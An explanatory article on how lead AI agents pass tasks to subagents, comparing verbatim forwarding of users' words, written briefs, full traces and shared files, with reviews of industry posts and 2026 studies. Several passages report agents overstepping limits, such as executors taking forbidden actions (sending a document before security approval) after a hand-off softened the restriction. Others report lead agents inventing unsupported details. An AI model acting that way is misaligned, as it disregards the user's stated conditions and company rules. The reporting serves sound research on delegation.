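# Passing the user's own words to AI subagents, or a brief written by the lead agent

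## What can a subagent be given to read when it starts?

An AI agent is a language model that works by calling tools in a loop. The model writes a request, such as a web search or a file to read; a program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input; the model then writes its next step. Many agent products let one agent start others. The *lead agent*, also called an orchestrator or a supervisor, receives the user's request, divides the work and starts *subagents*, which each do one part. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the research feature of the company's Claude assistant, in which a lead agent plans the research, starts three to five subagents that search in parallel, and compiles an answer from what they return.

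A subagent's *starting input* is everything it can read when it begins: its instructions, whatever it receives of the user's request and the conversation, and any files. It may contain the user's exact words, instructions written by the lead agent, the whole conversation up to that point, or a mixture of these. Builders have publicly disagreed about which to use since June 2025, when the companies Cognition and Anthropic appeared to take opposite sides.

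### How a lead agent delegates

A lead agent usually starts a subagent by calling a tool. In *Build a personal assistant with subagents*, a tutorial from the agent-software maker LangChain, the lead agent has one tool for calendar work and one for email, and each tool runs its own subagent. Suppose the user asks for a one-hour meeting with the design team next Tuesday at 2pm, and for an email reminding them to review some mockups. The lead agent calls the calendar tool with the text "meeting with the design team next Tuesday at 2pm for 1 hour". The program starts the calendar subagent and gives it that text where a user's message would normally go. The subagent makes its own tool calls and writes a closing message, and the program returns only that message to the lead agent.

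The subagent reads the lead agent's text as if a user had typed it, and has no copy of what the user did type. In the call to the email tool, the lead agent replaces the user's "them" with "the design team". The email subagent needs this change because it never receives the half of the sentence about the meeting. In another run in the tutorial, the user asks for a team standup at 9am tomorrow, but the text in the call adds "with Alice and Bob", whom the user has not mentioned. (The printed output may come from an older version of the query.) The calendar subagent reports a standup with Alice and Bob, because nothing in its input shows that the names were added.

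*SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source agent framework, attributes the risk to the interface between the lead agent and the subagent, which is a prompt in natural language. Ordinary software functions have typed inputs, so a program can reject a call that lacks a required date, but no program will reject a brief that omits one of the user's conditions. Specifying the task correctly therefore depends entirely on what the lead agent writes.

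Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) define the call more formally in *AOrchestra*. Their lead agent can either finish with an answer or delegate, which it does by filling in four fields, Φ = (I, C, T, M). I is the instruction, which gives the current objective and the criteria for success; C is the context the lead agent selects for the subtask; T is the set of tools; and M is the model the subagent runs on. The subagent can use only the tools in T and works only from I and C, so choosing its starting input means choosing I and C.

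In some frameworks, *handoff* means that one agent transfers control of the conversation to another and stops taking part. This differs from delegation, in which the lead agent stays in charge and collects the result.

### Context windows, tokens, and what a subagent cannot know

While it writes, a language model can draw on what it learned in training and on the text in its *context window*. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to working memory and counts everything in the request toward it: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), all messages, tool results, documents and tool descriptions. The output that the model is generating also counts. The window is measured in *tokens*, each of which may be a whole word, part of one or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. Most current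 Claude models have a window of one million tokens. The others have 200,000, which Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates with about 500 pages.

Providers also bill by the token, at different rates for input and output. *Prompt caching* lets a provider reuse input it has already processed and charge a fraction of the normal input price for it. Cached text still takes up room in the context window.

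Each subagent has its own context window, where it can read dozens of files or long test logs, and the lead agent's window receives only the final report. A subagent with a *fresh context* starts with none of the lead agent's history. According to Anthropic's documentation for its agent development kit, the lead agent then passes down only the text in the tool call. Most subagents in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also load other material. Anthropic's list of this material includes a system prompt and the project's instruction files, but not the conversation.

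Nous Research's *Delegation & Parallel Work*, a guide to the company's Hermes agent, gives the example of a subagent told to "fix the bug we were discussing", which cannot identify the bug because it wasn't part of the discussion. In its reference documentation, Nous Research contrasts a bad call, "Fix the error", with a good one that names the file, line and error message, explains that a parsing function returns nothing when a header is missing, and gives the project's location and Python version.

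A subagent can fill some gaps itself. With a search tool it can find a company's published prices, and with file access it can find the line with the error. It cannot look up a preference that the user expressed only in conversation, because no file or website contains it. Often it cannot ask the user either. Claude Code and Hermes both withhold the question-asking tool from subagents of this kind, though LangChain lets developers pause a subagent to collect the user's input. The lead agent may be able to send more information later. Claude Code lets it correct a subagent mid-task, and the orchestration rules in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, favor resuming a subagent that already has the relevant context over starting a new one. The same rules still require every subagent prompt to be self-contained, which is sensible because a later correction helps only if the lead agent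 notices that something was missing.

### Four starting inputs for one task

In an invented example, a user writes to a lead agent: "Compare the three payroll providers on our shortlist for a 40-person company in Portugal and Spain. Data must stay in the EU. Don't contact any of them. Leave out annual contracts unless one is clearly better." The lead agent opens the shortlist and replies that the providers are A, B and C. The user adds: "Drop the second one, their support was terrible." The lead agent then starts one subagent to research provider A and another to research provider C. The subagent for provider A could start with any of four inputs.

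The lead agent could write a *task brief*, meaning instructions in its own words, and pass on nothing else. A poor brief might read, "Research provider A's pricing, features and contract terms for a small European company." This replaces the 40 employees with "small" and Portugal and Spain with "European". It also omits the rule about where data must stay, the ban on contacting providers, and the preference about annual contracts and its exception. Anthropic recommends that a brief contain an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries for the task; this one has little beyond an objective. When lead agents in Anthropic's research system gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent investigated the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. A careful lead agent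 could have included every missing detail in the payroll brief, so the example is not evidence against briefs in general.

With the user's request plus a brief, the subagent reads both of the user's messages unchanged, then the sentence about provider A. Including the request word for word in the starting input is called *verbatim forwarding*. The subagent now has all the conditions, but it also has an instruction to compare three providers when it should research only one, and a remark about "the second one" on a list it may not have. The builder also has to decide what counts as the request. Forwarding only the first message would still include provider B, and the second can't be understood without the list.

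The third possibility is the *full history*, also called the trace: the user's messages, the lead agent's replies, its tool calls and their results. A subagent that starts from a copy of this history is a *fork*. In the payroll case, it would see the shortlist as the lead agent opened it, so "the second one" would be clear, and it would also see whatever else the lead agent had looked up by then. A fork still needs an instruction after the copied history to tell it which part of the work is its own, but "now research provider A" may be enough. Anthropic suggests using forks when any other subagent would need too much background to be useful, and for trying several approaches from the same starting point. As with any other subagent, the fork's own tool calls stay out of the lead agent's window.

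Finally, the lead agent could save material in a shared file and pass a pointer to it, such as "Read payroll-request.md, then research provider A." In an example from Nous Research, the lead agent collects search results on AI funding in a file, then gives a subagent the file's path and a description of the report it should write. The system can also load the file for the subagent at the start. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), a project that turns mathematics into machine-checkable proofs, the lead agent can attach a style guide, a list of statements already known to be false with their counterexamples, or a memo from an earlier agent that searched for useful lemmas. A bare path is shorter than the file's contents, but the subagent has to open the file. With either method, payroll-request.md could hold the user's two messages, the lead agent's notes on them,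 or both.

### The user's words and the amount of context

Arguments about these options often run two questions together. One is whether the user's exact words reach the subagent. The other is how much else reaches it. They can vary independently, as the payroll case shows:

| | Little other context | Much other context |
|---|---|---|
| **User's exact words absent** | The one-sentence brief on provider A | A long brief with the shortlist, the findings so far and a paraphrase of the user's conditions |
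| **User's exact words present** | Both user messages and the one-sentence brief | A fork, or a file with both user messages and the lead agent's notes |

The user's two messages come to 44 words, or about 60 tokens by OpenAI's rule of thumb, while the history of a long run can fill hundreds of thousands of tokens. A fork includes both the messages and the rest of the history, so a builder who finds that forks do better than short briefs cannot tell whether the messages alone would have been enough.

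Even a full history may not contain the user's exact words. When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, many systems replace its earlier part with a summary, a step called compaction. Zhu and colleagues warn that a summary can silently drop a constraint the user stated early on, and that later reasoning then relies on the incomplete summary. A fork made after compaction would copy a lot of context but only a paraphrase of the user's first message. Ruan and colleagues' scheme doesn't guarantee the user's wording either, because a lead agent could copy the request into the instruction field or the context field, but the definitions don't require it to do so.

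Four considerations bear on the choice. Fidelity is the extent to which the user's wishes reach the subagent intact. It typically fails through *hand-off loss*, when the lead agent knows a detail the subagent needs but doesn't pass it on. Scope confusion occurs when a subagent takes on the user's whole request, or another subagent's share, instead of its own part. Distraction is the harm that irrelevant text does to the subagent's work. It is a concern because models become less accurate as their input grows, as Anthropic notes. Resource use covers the tokens that all the agents read and write, the money those tokens cost and the time the user waits.

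## What did Cognition and Anthropic claim in June 2025?

Cognition sells Devin, an AI agent that writes software. On 12 June 2025 Walden Yan, one of the company's founders, published a post arguing against dividing a task among subagents. The next day Anthropic described its research feature, which divides tasks this way. Both posts were mainly about whether to use several agents, and discussed what subagents should read as part of that question. Neither company proposed giving subagents only the user's exact words.

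### Yan's case for sharing everything

Yan (2025), in *Don’t Build Multi-Agents*, wants agents that stay reliable over long runs, where small errors compound. He considers a common design in which an agent splits a task into parts, starts a subagent for each part and combines the results. Suppose the task is "build a Flappy Bird clone", after the phone game in which a bird flies through gaps between green pipes. The lead agent tells one subagent to build a moving background with green pipes and hit boxes (the areas that register a collision), and another to build a bird that moves up and down. The first subagent builds something that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second builds a bird that doesn't look like part of a game and moves nothing like the original. The agent combining the results then has two parts that don't belong together.

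Yan's wording of the two subtasks doesn't mention Flappy Bird. The lead agent had the name of the game but didn't pass it on, so this is hand-off loss. Passing on the user's five-word request would have supplied the name.

Yan anticipates the fix of copying the original task into every subagent's starting input, so that each subagent can see the request its part came from. He doesn't deny that this would help with Flappy Bird, but he thinks it falls short in a real product, where the user has probably sent several messages and no single one contains the task. The lead agent has probably also made tool calls before deciding how to divide the work, and the user's messages don't include the results. Any number of details in the messages and tool results could change how a subagent should interpret its part.

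Some of these reasons count more than others against forwarding the user's words. A builder can handle several user messages by forwarding all of them. A brief can supply what the lead agent learned from its tool calls, such as which payroll provider was "the second one". But Yan's point about details also applies to briefs. If nobody can tell in advance which details will matter, a lead agent that selects some for a brief will sometimes leave out one that a subagent needs.

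Yan's first principle therefore avoids selecting what to pass on: "Share context, and share full agent traces, not just individual messages". This asks for much more than the user's words. He objects to copying the request because it passes on too little. He gives no reason for keeping the request out of a subagent's starting input, and a full trace would normally contain it.

Yan made the same point in a September 2025 interview. According to the host's write-up, jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems*, context includes the user's message, the code files an agent has examined, the questions it has asked and the answers it has received. Yan thought subagents should see everything the main agent saw and did. He compared delegation to the game of telephone, in which a message changes as players whisper it down a line. He expected more information to be lost as users went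 back and forth with the system and the subtasks became more nuanced.

Even with full traces, the two subagents in the Flappy Bird project may know which game to copy and still produce a bird and a background in different visual styles, because neither can see what the other is doing. Yan's second principle covers this case: "Actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results". A subagent that draws a bird has to choose the bird's colors and level of detail, even if it never mentions those choices.

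A lead agent could prevent this conflict by choosing a style itself and writing it into both subagents' instructions. The user's request and a record of earlier work can't prevent it, because the user never specified a style and neither subagent has chosen one when they start. Yan attributes the clash to assumptions that nobody prescribed upfront, but in the post he doesn't consider how far a lead agent could get by prescribing them. He came closer in the interview, where he called planning a form of context management because an agent that commits to a structure early has less to re-explain later. A brief can therefore communicate decisions that the lead agent has made on the user's behalf, which verbatim forwarding and full traces can't do.

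Yan recommended ruling out, by default, any design that violates either principle. The simplest design that satisfies both is a single-threaded agent, which does the parts of the task one after another in one continuous history. When it draws the bird, that history includes the background it has already built. Yan also considered letting parallel agents talk through their conflicts, as engineers do, but judged that in 2025 this would be little more reliable than using one agent.

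On very long tasks, a single history eventually overflows the context window, so Yan suggests adding a second model that compresses it into key details, events and decisions. He warns that this is hard to get right and says Cognition had fine-tuned a smaller model for it. Compression brings back the problem that full traces were meant to solve, because a model must again decide what to keep. But Cognition could train a model for that one job, and the summary would cover the whole run, whereas a brief covers one subtask.

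The post contains no measurements, and Yan admits that the Flappy Bird story may seem contrived. He does give one example from real products. In 2024, many coding tools had a large model describe a change in words and a small model rewrite the file to match. The small model often made the wrong edit because the description was slightly ambiguous, and by 2025 builders more often had a single model decide on the edit and make it. In the interview, Yan attributed many such errors to details that the large model had left out. A more capable subagent might have resolved some of the ambiguities.

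### Anthropic's instructions for writing a brief

Anthropic's Research feature used the kind of design that Yan advised against. In the version Anthropic described, the lead agent could start more subagents after reading the first findings, but it could not steer subagents while they worked, and subagents could not coordinate with one another. The brief was therefore the lead agent's only chance to tell a subagent what the user wanted.

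Anthropic had also found that short instructions led subagents to misread tasks and duplicate searches, as in the semiconductor case. But it responded by teaching the lead agent to write better briefs, rather than by sending subagents the lead agent's history. The next day, Willison (2025) reported in *Anthropic*, a weblog note on the post, that the company had added example prompts from the system to its open-source cookbook. Chiao (2025) reproduces the English prompts in full in *Anthropic 是如何构建 Multi-Agent Research 系统的*, a Chinese translation of the post.

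In the lead agent's prompt, Anthropic calls for extremely detailed, specific and clear instructions to every subagent. It lists what they should include, as appropriate:

- a research objective, ideally only one per subagent
- the expected output, such as a list of entities or an answer to a specific question
- background that bears on what the user asked, and the part that this subagent's work plays in the overall plan
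- the main questions that the subagent has to settle
- suggested starting points, with a standard for reliable sources and a list of unreliable ones to avoid
- the specific tools to use
- precise limits on scope, if the task needs them

Only the item on background mentions the user, and it calls for context *about* the user's question. Anthropic's prompt neither requires nor forbids including the question itself. Another instruction, to describe everything a subagent needs "in the fewest words possible", discourages long quotations. A lead agent following these instructions would probably pass on a condensed paraphrase of whatever it considered relevant. The subagent's own prompt introduces the brief as a clear task from a lead agent and has no separate place for the user's query. The published prompts are examples, so the live product could have supplied the query another way.

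The lead agent's prompt also contains an example brief of about 160 words on the semiconductor shortage. It names industry analysts, government programs in several countries, and chip manufacturers whose quarterly reports the subagent should read. It also specifies the topics to cover and the kind of report to return. Although Anthropic's list includes background on the user's question, this brief has none. A subagent couldn't tell from it whether the user was an investor, a student or someone who buys chips for a car factory. That may not matter for a general survey of the shortage, but if the user had mentioned a particular factory's needs, the subagent would know only what the lead agent chose to include about them.

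Yan's reasons for wanting full traces apply only weakly when the first subagents start. In the prompt, Anthropic tells the lead agent that the user will not clarify their query and that it must not ask the user questions. It should start subagents as soon as it has finished planning and any quick investigation of its own. At that point the history may contain one user message, a plan and very few tool results. Forwarding the query would pass on nearly everything the user had said, and would usually take a few dozen words.

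Later rounds are more like the situation Yan had in mind. In one example from the prompt, which compares tax systems across the EU, a subagent first retrieves the list of member countries. The lead agent then decides which factors to compare, and four more subagents research the countries by region. Those four need the list and the chosen factors, which appear in no user message, so they need a brief or part of the history whether or not they also receive the query.

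Anthropic did recommend bypassing the lead agent when subagents return results. In an appendix to its post, it suggests that subagents save reports, code and other large outputs to files and give the lead agent only a reference to them, to minimize what it, too, calls a game of telephone. The same reasoning could apply to the user's request, which a system can store once for every subagent to read, but Anthropic doesn't discuss this in the post.

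### What the 90.2% gain measured

Anthropic also reported that a system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research evaluation. Anthropic gives neither the two scores nor the full set of questions. The percentage is presumably relative, so if the single agent had scored 40 out of 100, the multi-agent system would have scored about 76. One question was to name all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent searched for them one after another and failed, while the multi-agent system found the correct answers after the lead agent divided the search among subagents.

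This evaluation compared a multi-agent system with a single agent that had no subagents, so it did not test what subagents should read. Anthropic reports no test in which the same subagents received different starting inputs. Such a test would keep the models, tools and token budget the same and change only the text that subagents begin with, for instance by adding the user's query to the brief in half of the runs. If the evaluated system used briefs as the post describes, the 90.2% figure shows that a system built on them can do well at research, but not whether the user's exact words would have raised the score further, lowered it or made no difference.

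Anthropic attributes the benefit mainly to several agents spending more tokens on a problem. It analyzed results on BrowseComp, OpenAI's test of how well agents find obscure information on the web, and found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. The subagents' starting input isn't one of these three factors, but it could still matter. If every run used briefs of similar quality, the briefs would explain little of the difference in performance between runs.

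The board-member question is also easy to delegate. A subagent told to "find the board members of this company" would gain almost nothing from learning that the user wants the same information about dozens of other companies. An evaluation made up of such questions would test briefs on the tasks they suit best. The payroll request would be a harder test, because the subagents' work depends on conditions the user stated for the whole comparison.

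### How far the two posts conflict

An AI newsletter covered the two posts under the headline *Cognition vs Anthropic*. Simon Willison, who had doubted that multi-agent systems were worth the trouble, wrote that Anthropic's post had convinced him. Other readers thought the two companies disagreed less than the posts' titles suggested.

Chase (2025), in *How and when to build multi-agent systems*, argued that both posts treat supplying agents with context as a central difficulty. Chase writes for LangChain, which sells tools for building both single-agent and multi-agent systems. He also argued that agents can divide reading more easily than writing, which explains much of the apparent conflict between the posts. Subagents can search in parallel and report what they find, but when they write code or prose in parallel, their parts have to fit together, and Chase expects conflicting decisions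 to do far more harm there. Research is mostly reading, and Anthropic leaves the one large piece of writing, the final report, to a single agent. Its published prompt forbids the lead agent to delegate that report to a subagent.

Anthropic conceded much of Yan's point about coding. It wrote that multi-agent systems were a poor fit for work in which all agents must share the same context or depend heavily on one another. It also said that most coding tasks have fewer parts that agents can truly do in parallel than research does, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating with and delegating to other agents in real time. Yan accepted one use of subagents. As of June 2025, he wrote, subagents in Anthropic's Claude Code usually just answered a question, wrote no code and never worked in parallel with the main agent. He thought this restriction made sense because a subagent without the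 main agent's context can't do much beyond answering a well-defined question. The benefit is that the subagent's searches stay out of the main agent's history.

A poor brief does less harm when subagents only read, but it can still leave out something important. If the subagent for payroll provider A never learns that data must stay in the EU, its report may not mention where the provider stores data. The lead agent still has the user's messages, so it can notice the gap and ask again. A coding subagent that misses such a condition may build the wrong assumption into several parts of a program before anyone notices. Yan pointed out in his interview that read-only subagents can still return contradictory findings, which the main agent has to reconcile without having seen everything they saw.

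In a social-media thread, *The Case Against Multi-Agents*, Kellogg also found the conflict only apparent. He pointed to a question that the choice of task doesn't settle, namely whether a model can work out what another agent needs to know. People can usually do this when they brief a colleague. Kellogg read Yan as arguing that the language models of the time could not, and remarked that Anthropic "dwells in the future". He added that Yan's own compression model is a second agent.

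Both companies selected what to keep once a history grew too long. Anthropic had agents summarize finished phases of work and store essential information outside the context window. Yan would wait until the history no longer fit, then have a model built for the purpose choose what to keep. Anthropic had the lead agent choose what to pass to every subagent from the start, and worked on the instructions the lead agent followed. Neither post measured how often a lead agent omits something a subagent needed, which would help in deciding between the two approaches.

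The posts therefore contain little about combining a brief with the user's exact words. Yan considers copying the request but moves on to full traces because he is concerned about what the request leaves out. Anthropic describes what a good brief contains but doesn't mention adding the user's words to it. Yan's argument supports giving subagents more context, but not the view that the user's words are enough. The 90.2% result isn't evidence for or against verbatim forwarding.

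### How the positions changed by 2026

Anthropic's advice had become more cautious by January 2026. *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)* describes teams that spent months building elaborate multi-agent systems, then matched their results by improving a single agent's prompt. Anthropic now used "telephone game" for the problem Yan had described, the loss of information each time work passes from one agent to another. It recommended dividing work by the context each part needs. For example, the agent that builds a feature should also write its tests, because a separate testing agent wouldn't know why the first one had made its choices. Research on Asian and European markets can go to different subagents, since neither needs to know what the other has found.

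The sample code in that article handles the user's wording differently for different kinds of subagent. A research subagent receives the word "Research" and the name of one facet of the query. A subagent that checks finished code receives the same requirements text as the agent that wrote the code, along with a list of changed files and instructions for testing. Anthropic doesn't comment on the difference, and short samples leave a lot out. One plausible reason is that a checker has to judge whether the work meets all the requirements, and a paraphrase that dropped one could make a faulty program look complete.

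In April, Yan (2026) revisited his position in *Multi-Agents*. He lists the two principles again, this time as Cognition's past advice, but the first is now "Share as much context as possible between the agents". Agents should see the same sources of information, work from the same to-do list or plan files, and have the same understanding of the overall task. Builders should help them communicate if necessary. Yan no longer calls for sharing full traces, and he doesn't mention the change. A shared file with the user's request and the current plan could satisfy much of the new principle, though it would not have satisfied the 2025 version.

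Cognition had also begun to vary how much context a subagent received according to its job. Its code reviewer works best with none of the coding agent's context, while a stronger model that the coding agent can consult for advice gets a copy of the coding agent's full history.

Yan kept the second principle almost unchanged. Parallel agents that write still make conflicting choices about style, code patterns and unusual cases, and he reports that most ideas for swarms of these agents have found little use. He recommends keeping writes single-threaded and having other agents advise or review. He also notes that in 2025 his post and Anthropic's had similarly concluded that subagents should be used first for read-only tasks.

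Yan now writes that models have learned to understand the limits of their own context and to distill it for collaborators, the ability that Kellogg had identified as the crux. He still describes failures in a newer arrangement, where one Devin manages others that each take a piece of a larger project. The managing agents tend to give overly prescriptive instructions, which backfires when they don't know the code well. They also assume that the agents they start can see information that only the manager has. Yan says that transferring context without "drowning the receiver" is still an open problem.

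## What does a lead agent's brief leave out, and what does it add?

In 2026, several research groups measured how one agent's instructions to another lose or change information. A brief can go wrong in four ways. An *omission* leaves out something the subagent needs. A *substitution* replaces something the user specified with a vaguer or weaker version. An *unsupported addition* is a detail that came from neither the user nor anything the lead agent looked up. *Over-prescription* means telling the subagent how to do its work in more detail than the lead agent's knowledge justifies.

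The poor payroll brief has the first two faults. "Small" and "European" are substitutions, and the brief omits the conditions on data storage, contact with providers and annual contracts. It also narrows "compare the three" to provider A, but only because the lead agent is dividing the work. The brief adds "pricing, features and contract terms", which is reasonable because someone comparing payroll providers will want to know these things. Calling the company "a 40-person technology startup" would be an unsupported addition, because the user never mentioned an industry. Telling the subagent to use only provider A's own website would be over-prescription if the lead agent hadn't checked whether the site includes the provider's data storage location.

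The subagent may be able to make up for an omission. For example, it might check where the provider keeps payroll records without being told to, because they are sensitive. A substitution gives it less reason to check, because "European" looks like a complete specification. A price quoted for a company in Germany would satisfy the brief but be of little use to the user.

### A missing field name in AppSci-Bench

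To count omissions, a researcher has to establish what the subagent needed, whether the lead agent had it and whether it was passed on. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) found a detail for which a program can check all three. Their benchmark tests how well language models build AI agents for businesses. The model interviews a simulated business user, explores the company's data and services, and then builds an agent, such as one that reviews contracts for policy violations. The researchers run the agent on cases the model has not seen.

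In the researchers' setup, a lead agent conducts the interview and a coding subagent writes the software. The lead agent calls the subagent by filling in two free-text fields, `task` and `context`. Each call starts a new conversation, so the subagent sees only those fields and whatever files earlier calls left in the workspace. The lead agent's instructions include "Provide clear, specific task descriptions" and "Include relevant context", but no requirement to copy anything word for word.

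Among other things, the subagent needs to know how the finished agent will receive attached documents, and the lead agent's system prompt contains this information. Each attachment arrives as an object with three fields, `file_type`, `file_name` and `file_data`. The document itself is in `file_data`, encoded as text, and software that looks for it under any other name won't find it.

In one build, with Claude Opus 4.8, the lead agent mentioned optional "files" and added, "The document text is whatever is in the input", so the subagent had to guess the field name. Its code looked for the document under `content`, `data` and `b64`, but not under `file_data`, and the finished agent reviewed contracts without seeing them. It still scored 0.37 out of 1, and a developer who looked only at the score might have blamed the agent's judgment. In a sibling build, the lead agent told the subagent to "base64-decode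 its file data", and the result scored 0.50.

Srivastava and colleagues audited all 292 builds that had produced code in this setup, which covered seven models. They ran two checks. In the three tasks with attachments, a build failed if its code never referred to `file_data`. In the three tasks with a compulsory response format, a build failed if the evaluation rejected at least half of its answers for breaking that format. The researchers then assigned each failure to one of three causes:

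- hand-off loss, if the lead agent had the field name but no call to a subagent contained it
- an elicitation gap, if the lead agent never obtained the field name in the first place
- an implementation error, if the subagent received the field name and still got the code wrong

They found hand-off loss in 29 of the 292 builds, or 9.9%. All 29 involved the attachment format, which mattered in only 126 builds, so the rate among those builds was 23%. The 25 failures over response formats had other causes. In 19, the lead agent had never found out which fields the business required, and in 6, the subagent made a mistake with fields it had received.

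The contract-review task, which the researchers call compliance review, accounted for 24 of the 29 losses, out of 42 builds. Builds of this task with a hand-off loss averaged 0.18, and the rest averaged 0.44. The loss may not explain the whole difference, because weaker models lost the field name more often and would probably have built worse agents anyway.

A task about customer calls used the same attachment format, but only 1 of its 42 builds lost the field name. Its specification includes the instruction to "decode file_data to read the transcript". The compliance specification has no section on the interface, so the lead agent had to remember a line from its general instructions and recognize that the subagent would need it. This suggests that lead agents are better at passing on details from the task description than from elsewhere in their context.

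The missing detail in all 29 cases was an interface specification. In compliance review, the business user's words would not have supplied it, so forwarding them verbatim would not have prevented the loss. The result supports Yan's more general argument that a lead agent choosing details for a brief will sometimes leave out one that matters. It also shows that exact copying can matter for text the user didn't write. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give the subagent the specification as a file. Three of the models also ran in their makers' own coding tools, where the same agent read the specification and wrote the code, and none of their builds failed to read attachments.

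The 9.9% rate is a lower bound on hand-off loss, even for these field names, because the audit counted an implementation error if the lead agent passed on the name only after the subagent had written the code. The audit also could not cover business rules, test conditions or the user's answers in the interview. A lead agent could correctly express "Data must stay in the EU" in many ways, so a program can't check for it by searching the brief for exact text, as it can with `file_data`. The rate is also a poor guide to how often briefs lose users' conditions, because software often needs a field name letter for letter, while a good paraphrase of a condition would do no harm.

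Some omissions come to light quickly because the subagent can't act without the missing information. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark in which specialized agents share work in a simulated enterprise, lists delegation with insufficient information as a recurring failure, after which the receiving agent asks for clarification or stalls. A missing restriction can go unnoticed because the subagent can work without it. The subagent researching provider A can finish its work without knowing that the user banned contact with providers, and if it has an email tool, it may write to the sales department for a quote.

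### Requirements that turn into remarks

A brief can mention everything the user mentioned and still leave out what the user required. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) gives the example of the rule "do not delete outside auth", where "auth" is presumably the part of a program that handles logins. An agent later works from the version "clean up irrelevant files". Both versions are about deleting files, but the second lets the agent delete files outside auth if it judges them irrelevant.

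*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how such changes affect an agent's behavior. In one of its office scenarios, an agent has to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline. Company policy requires a security review before anyone shares the document, and nobody has approved it yet. One model call reads the full record and identifies the missing approval as a reason to stop. Another writes a hand-off message. A third, the executor, chooses what to do based on that message, the goal and a list of possible actions, without seeing the full policy.

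In the researchers' example of a failure, a hand-off message calls the approval "a formality that will be completed after". The executor acknowledges that the approval is missing but still asks to send the summary. The message mentions the approval and invents nothing about the document, but it presents the approval as paperwork rather than as a condition for sending the document.

The main experiment had 1,296 runs on six model configurations. In every run, the first call correctly identified the restriction, so the researchers could trace later failures to the hand-off. When the message passed on the original restriction directly, no executor chose a forbidden action. In one altered condition, the message left the unresolved approval for the next agent to resolve. The restriction lost its force in 76.7% of those messages, and executors chose a forbidden action in 60.8% of the runs. With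 repeated summarizing, the restriction lost its force in 97.2% of messages, but executors chose a forbidden action in only 31.9% of runs.

These percentages don't measure how often an ordinary lead agent weakens a requirement, because Sun and colleagues designed the altered conditions to produce this kind of damage and the scenarios were artificial. They also told the executor to treat the message as authoritative and to stop for an explicit restriction but not for a caveat. A more cautious subagent might have asked about the approval.

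The repair experiments are more useful for deciding what a brief should contain. The researchers gave each of 64 damaged messages to two executors. Without repair, the executors recognized the restriction in 6.2% of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2%. The researchers then added four pieces of information: that the action must stop, what was missing, who could approve it and what the agent could do in the meantime. Recognition rose to 99.2% and forbidden actions fell to zero.

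In a related test with newly written messages, adding only the label that marked the restriction as a reason to stop reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero. Adding only an accurate description of the missing approval left them at 73.4%. This is partly because the executor's instructions told it to respond to explicit restrictions.

The payroll brief could fail in the same way. If the lead agent turned "Data must stay in the EU" into "note where the provider stores data", the subagent might report that provider A keeps its records in Virginia and then recommend it for its low price. Checking that the brief covered data storage would not reveal the missing requirement. Quoting the user's sentence would have kept the "must", but so would a careful paraphrase. Sun and colleagues repaired the messages with a structured description of the restriction, not a quotation from a user.

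They also tried leaving the damaged messages alone and telling the executor to check whether it was authorized to act. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%. The instruction protects the user in that run, but the message is still wrong, and another agent that reads it without the instruction may make the original mistake.

### Details the user never gave

The names Alice and Bob in LangChain's calendar example appear to be unsupported additions. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) studied such additions in web searches. They asked four models from 2025 for the release years of books, the ages of Nobel laureates, countries' growth rates and the launch years of products. Each question was easy to divide because it covered several independent items.

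The researchers compared several arrangements. In one, a single agent could search the web and open pages itself. In another, called forced delegation, a lead agent without search tools had to divide the question and give each part to a subagent that could search. The researchers instructed the lead agent to make each part self-contained. The subagent was a separate instance of the same model, and it started with only its own general instructions and the lead agent's text.

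They also divided each set of questions by the models' *knowledge cutoff*, the date at which a model's training data end. A lead agent may recognize a book from 2016 but can't have learned about one published after the cutoff. On facts from before the cutoff, the single agent and forced delegation both averaged 0.77 accuracy. On later facts, the single agent scored 0.75 and forced delegation 0.66. Letting the lead agent answer some parts from memory didn't help, as accuracy was 0.74 on earlier facts and 0.64 on later ones.

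One of the later books was *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5, the lead agent, told its subagent to find the release year of "the song 'The Night We Met' by Lord Huron". The subagent answered 2015, which was correct for the song, so the user got a wrong answer. In another case, GPT-5 described *The Calamity Club*, also a 2026 novel, as a film or short film. The subagent came across evidence of the novel three times in its search results, but kept to the brief and guessed 1913. GPT-5 used that year in its final answer.

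It isn't clear that the user's exact words would have prevented these mistakes. As quoted in the paper, the question asks for "the release year for each of the following" and doesn't say that the titles are books. A subagent given only the title would have had to work out which *The Night We Met* the user meant. The full question would have given it four other book titles as a clue. GPT-5 had that clue when it wrote the brief and still chose the song, but the subagent could at least have searched for both.

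To find out how often such additions were right, Stojanovska and colleagues had another model compare each item in the user's question with the first brief written about it. For the single agent, they used its first search query. This table gives the percentage of correct descriptions among those that specified a type of work, such as a novel, film or song:

| Model | Single agent, older books | Single agent, 2026 books | Forced delegation, older books | Forced delegation, 2026 books |
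|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91 | 63 | 93 | 6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58 | 28 | 58 | 21 |
| Qwen3-30B | 82 | – | 69 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99 | 0 | 64 | 0 |

A dash means that the paper gives no percentage. GPT-5 also added authors to its briefs, and 95% of them were correct for older books but none were for 2026 books, though it added authors much less often to the later briefs. The percentages don't show how many books were affected, so a model that described only a few books, all wrongly, would score zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero on the 2026 books, but its accuracy fell only from 0.90 as a single agent to 0.81 under forced delegation, while GPT-5's fell from 0.91 to 0.60.

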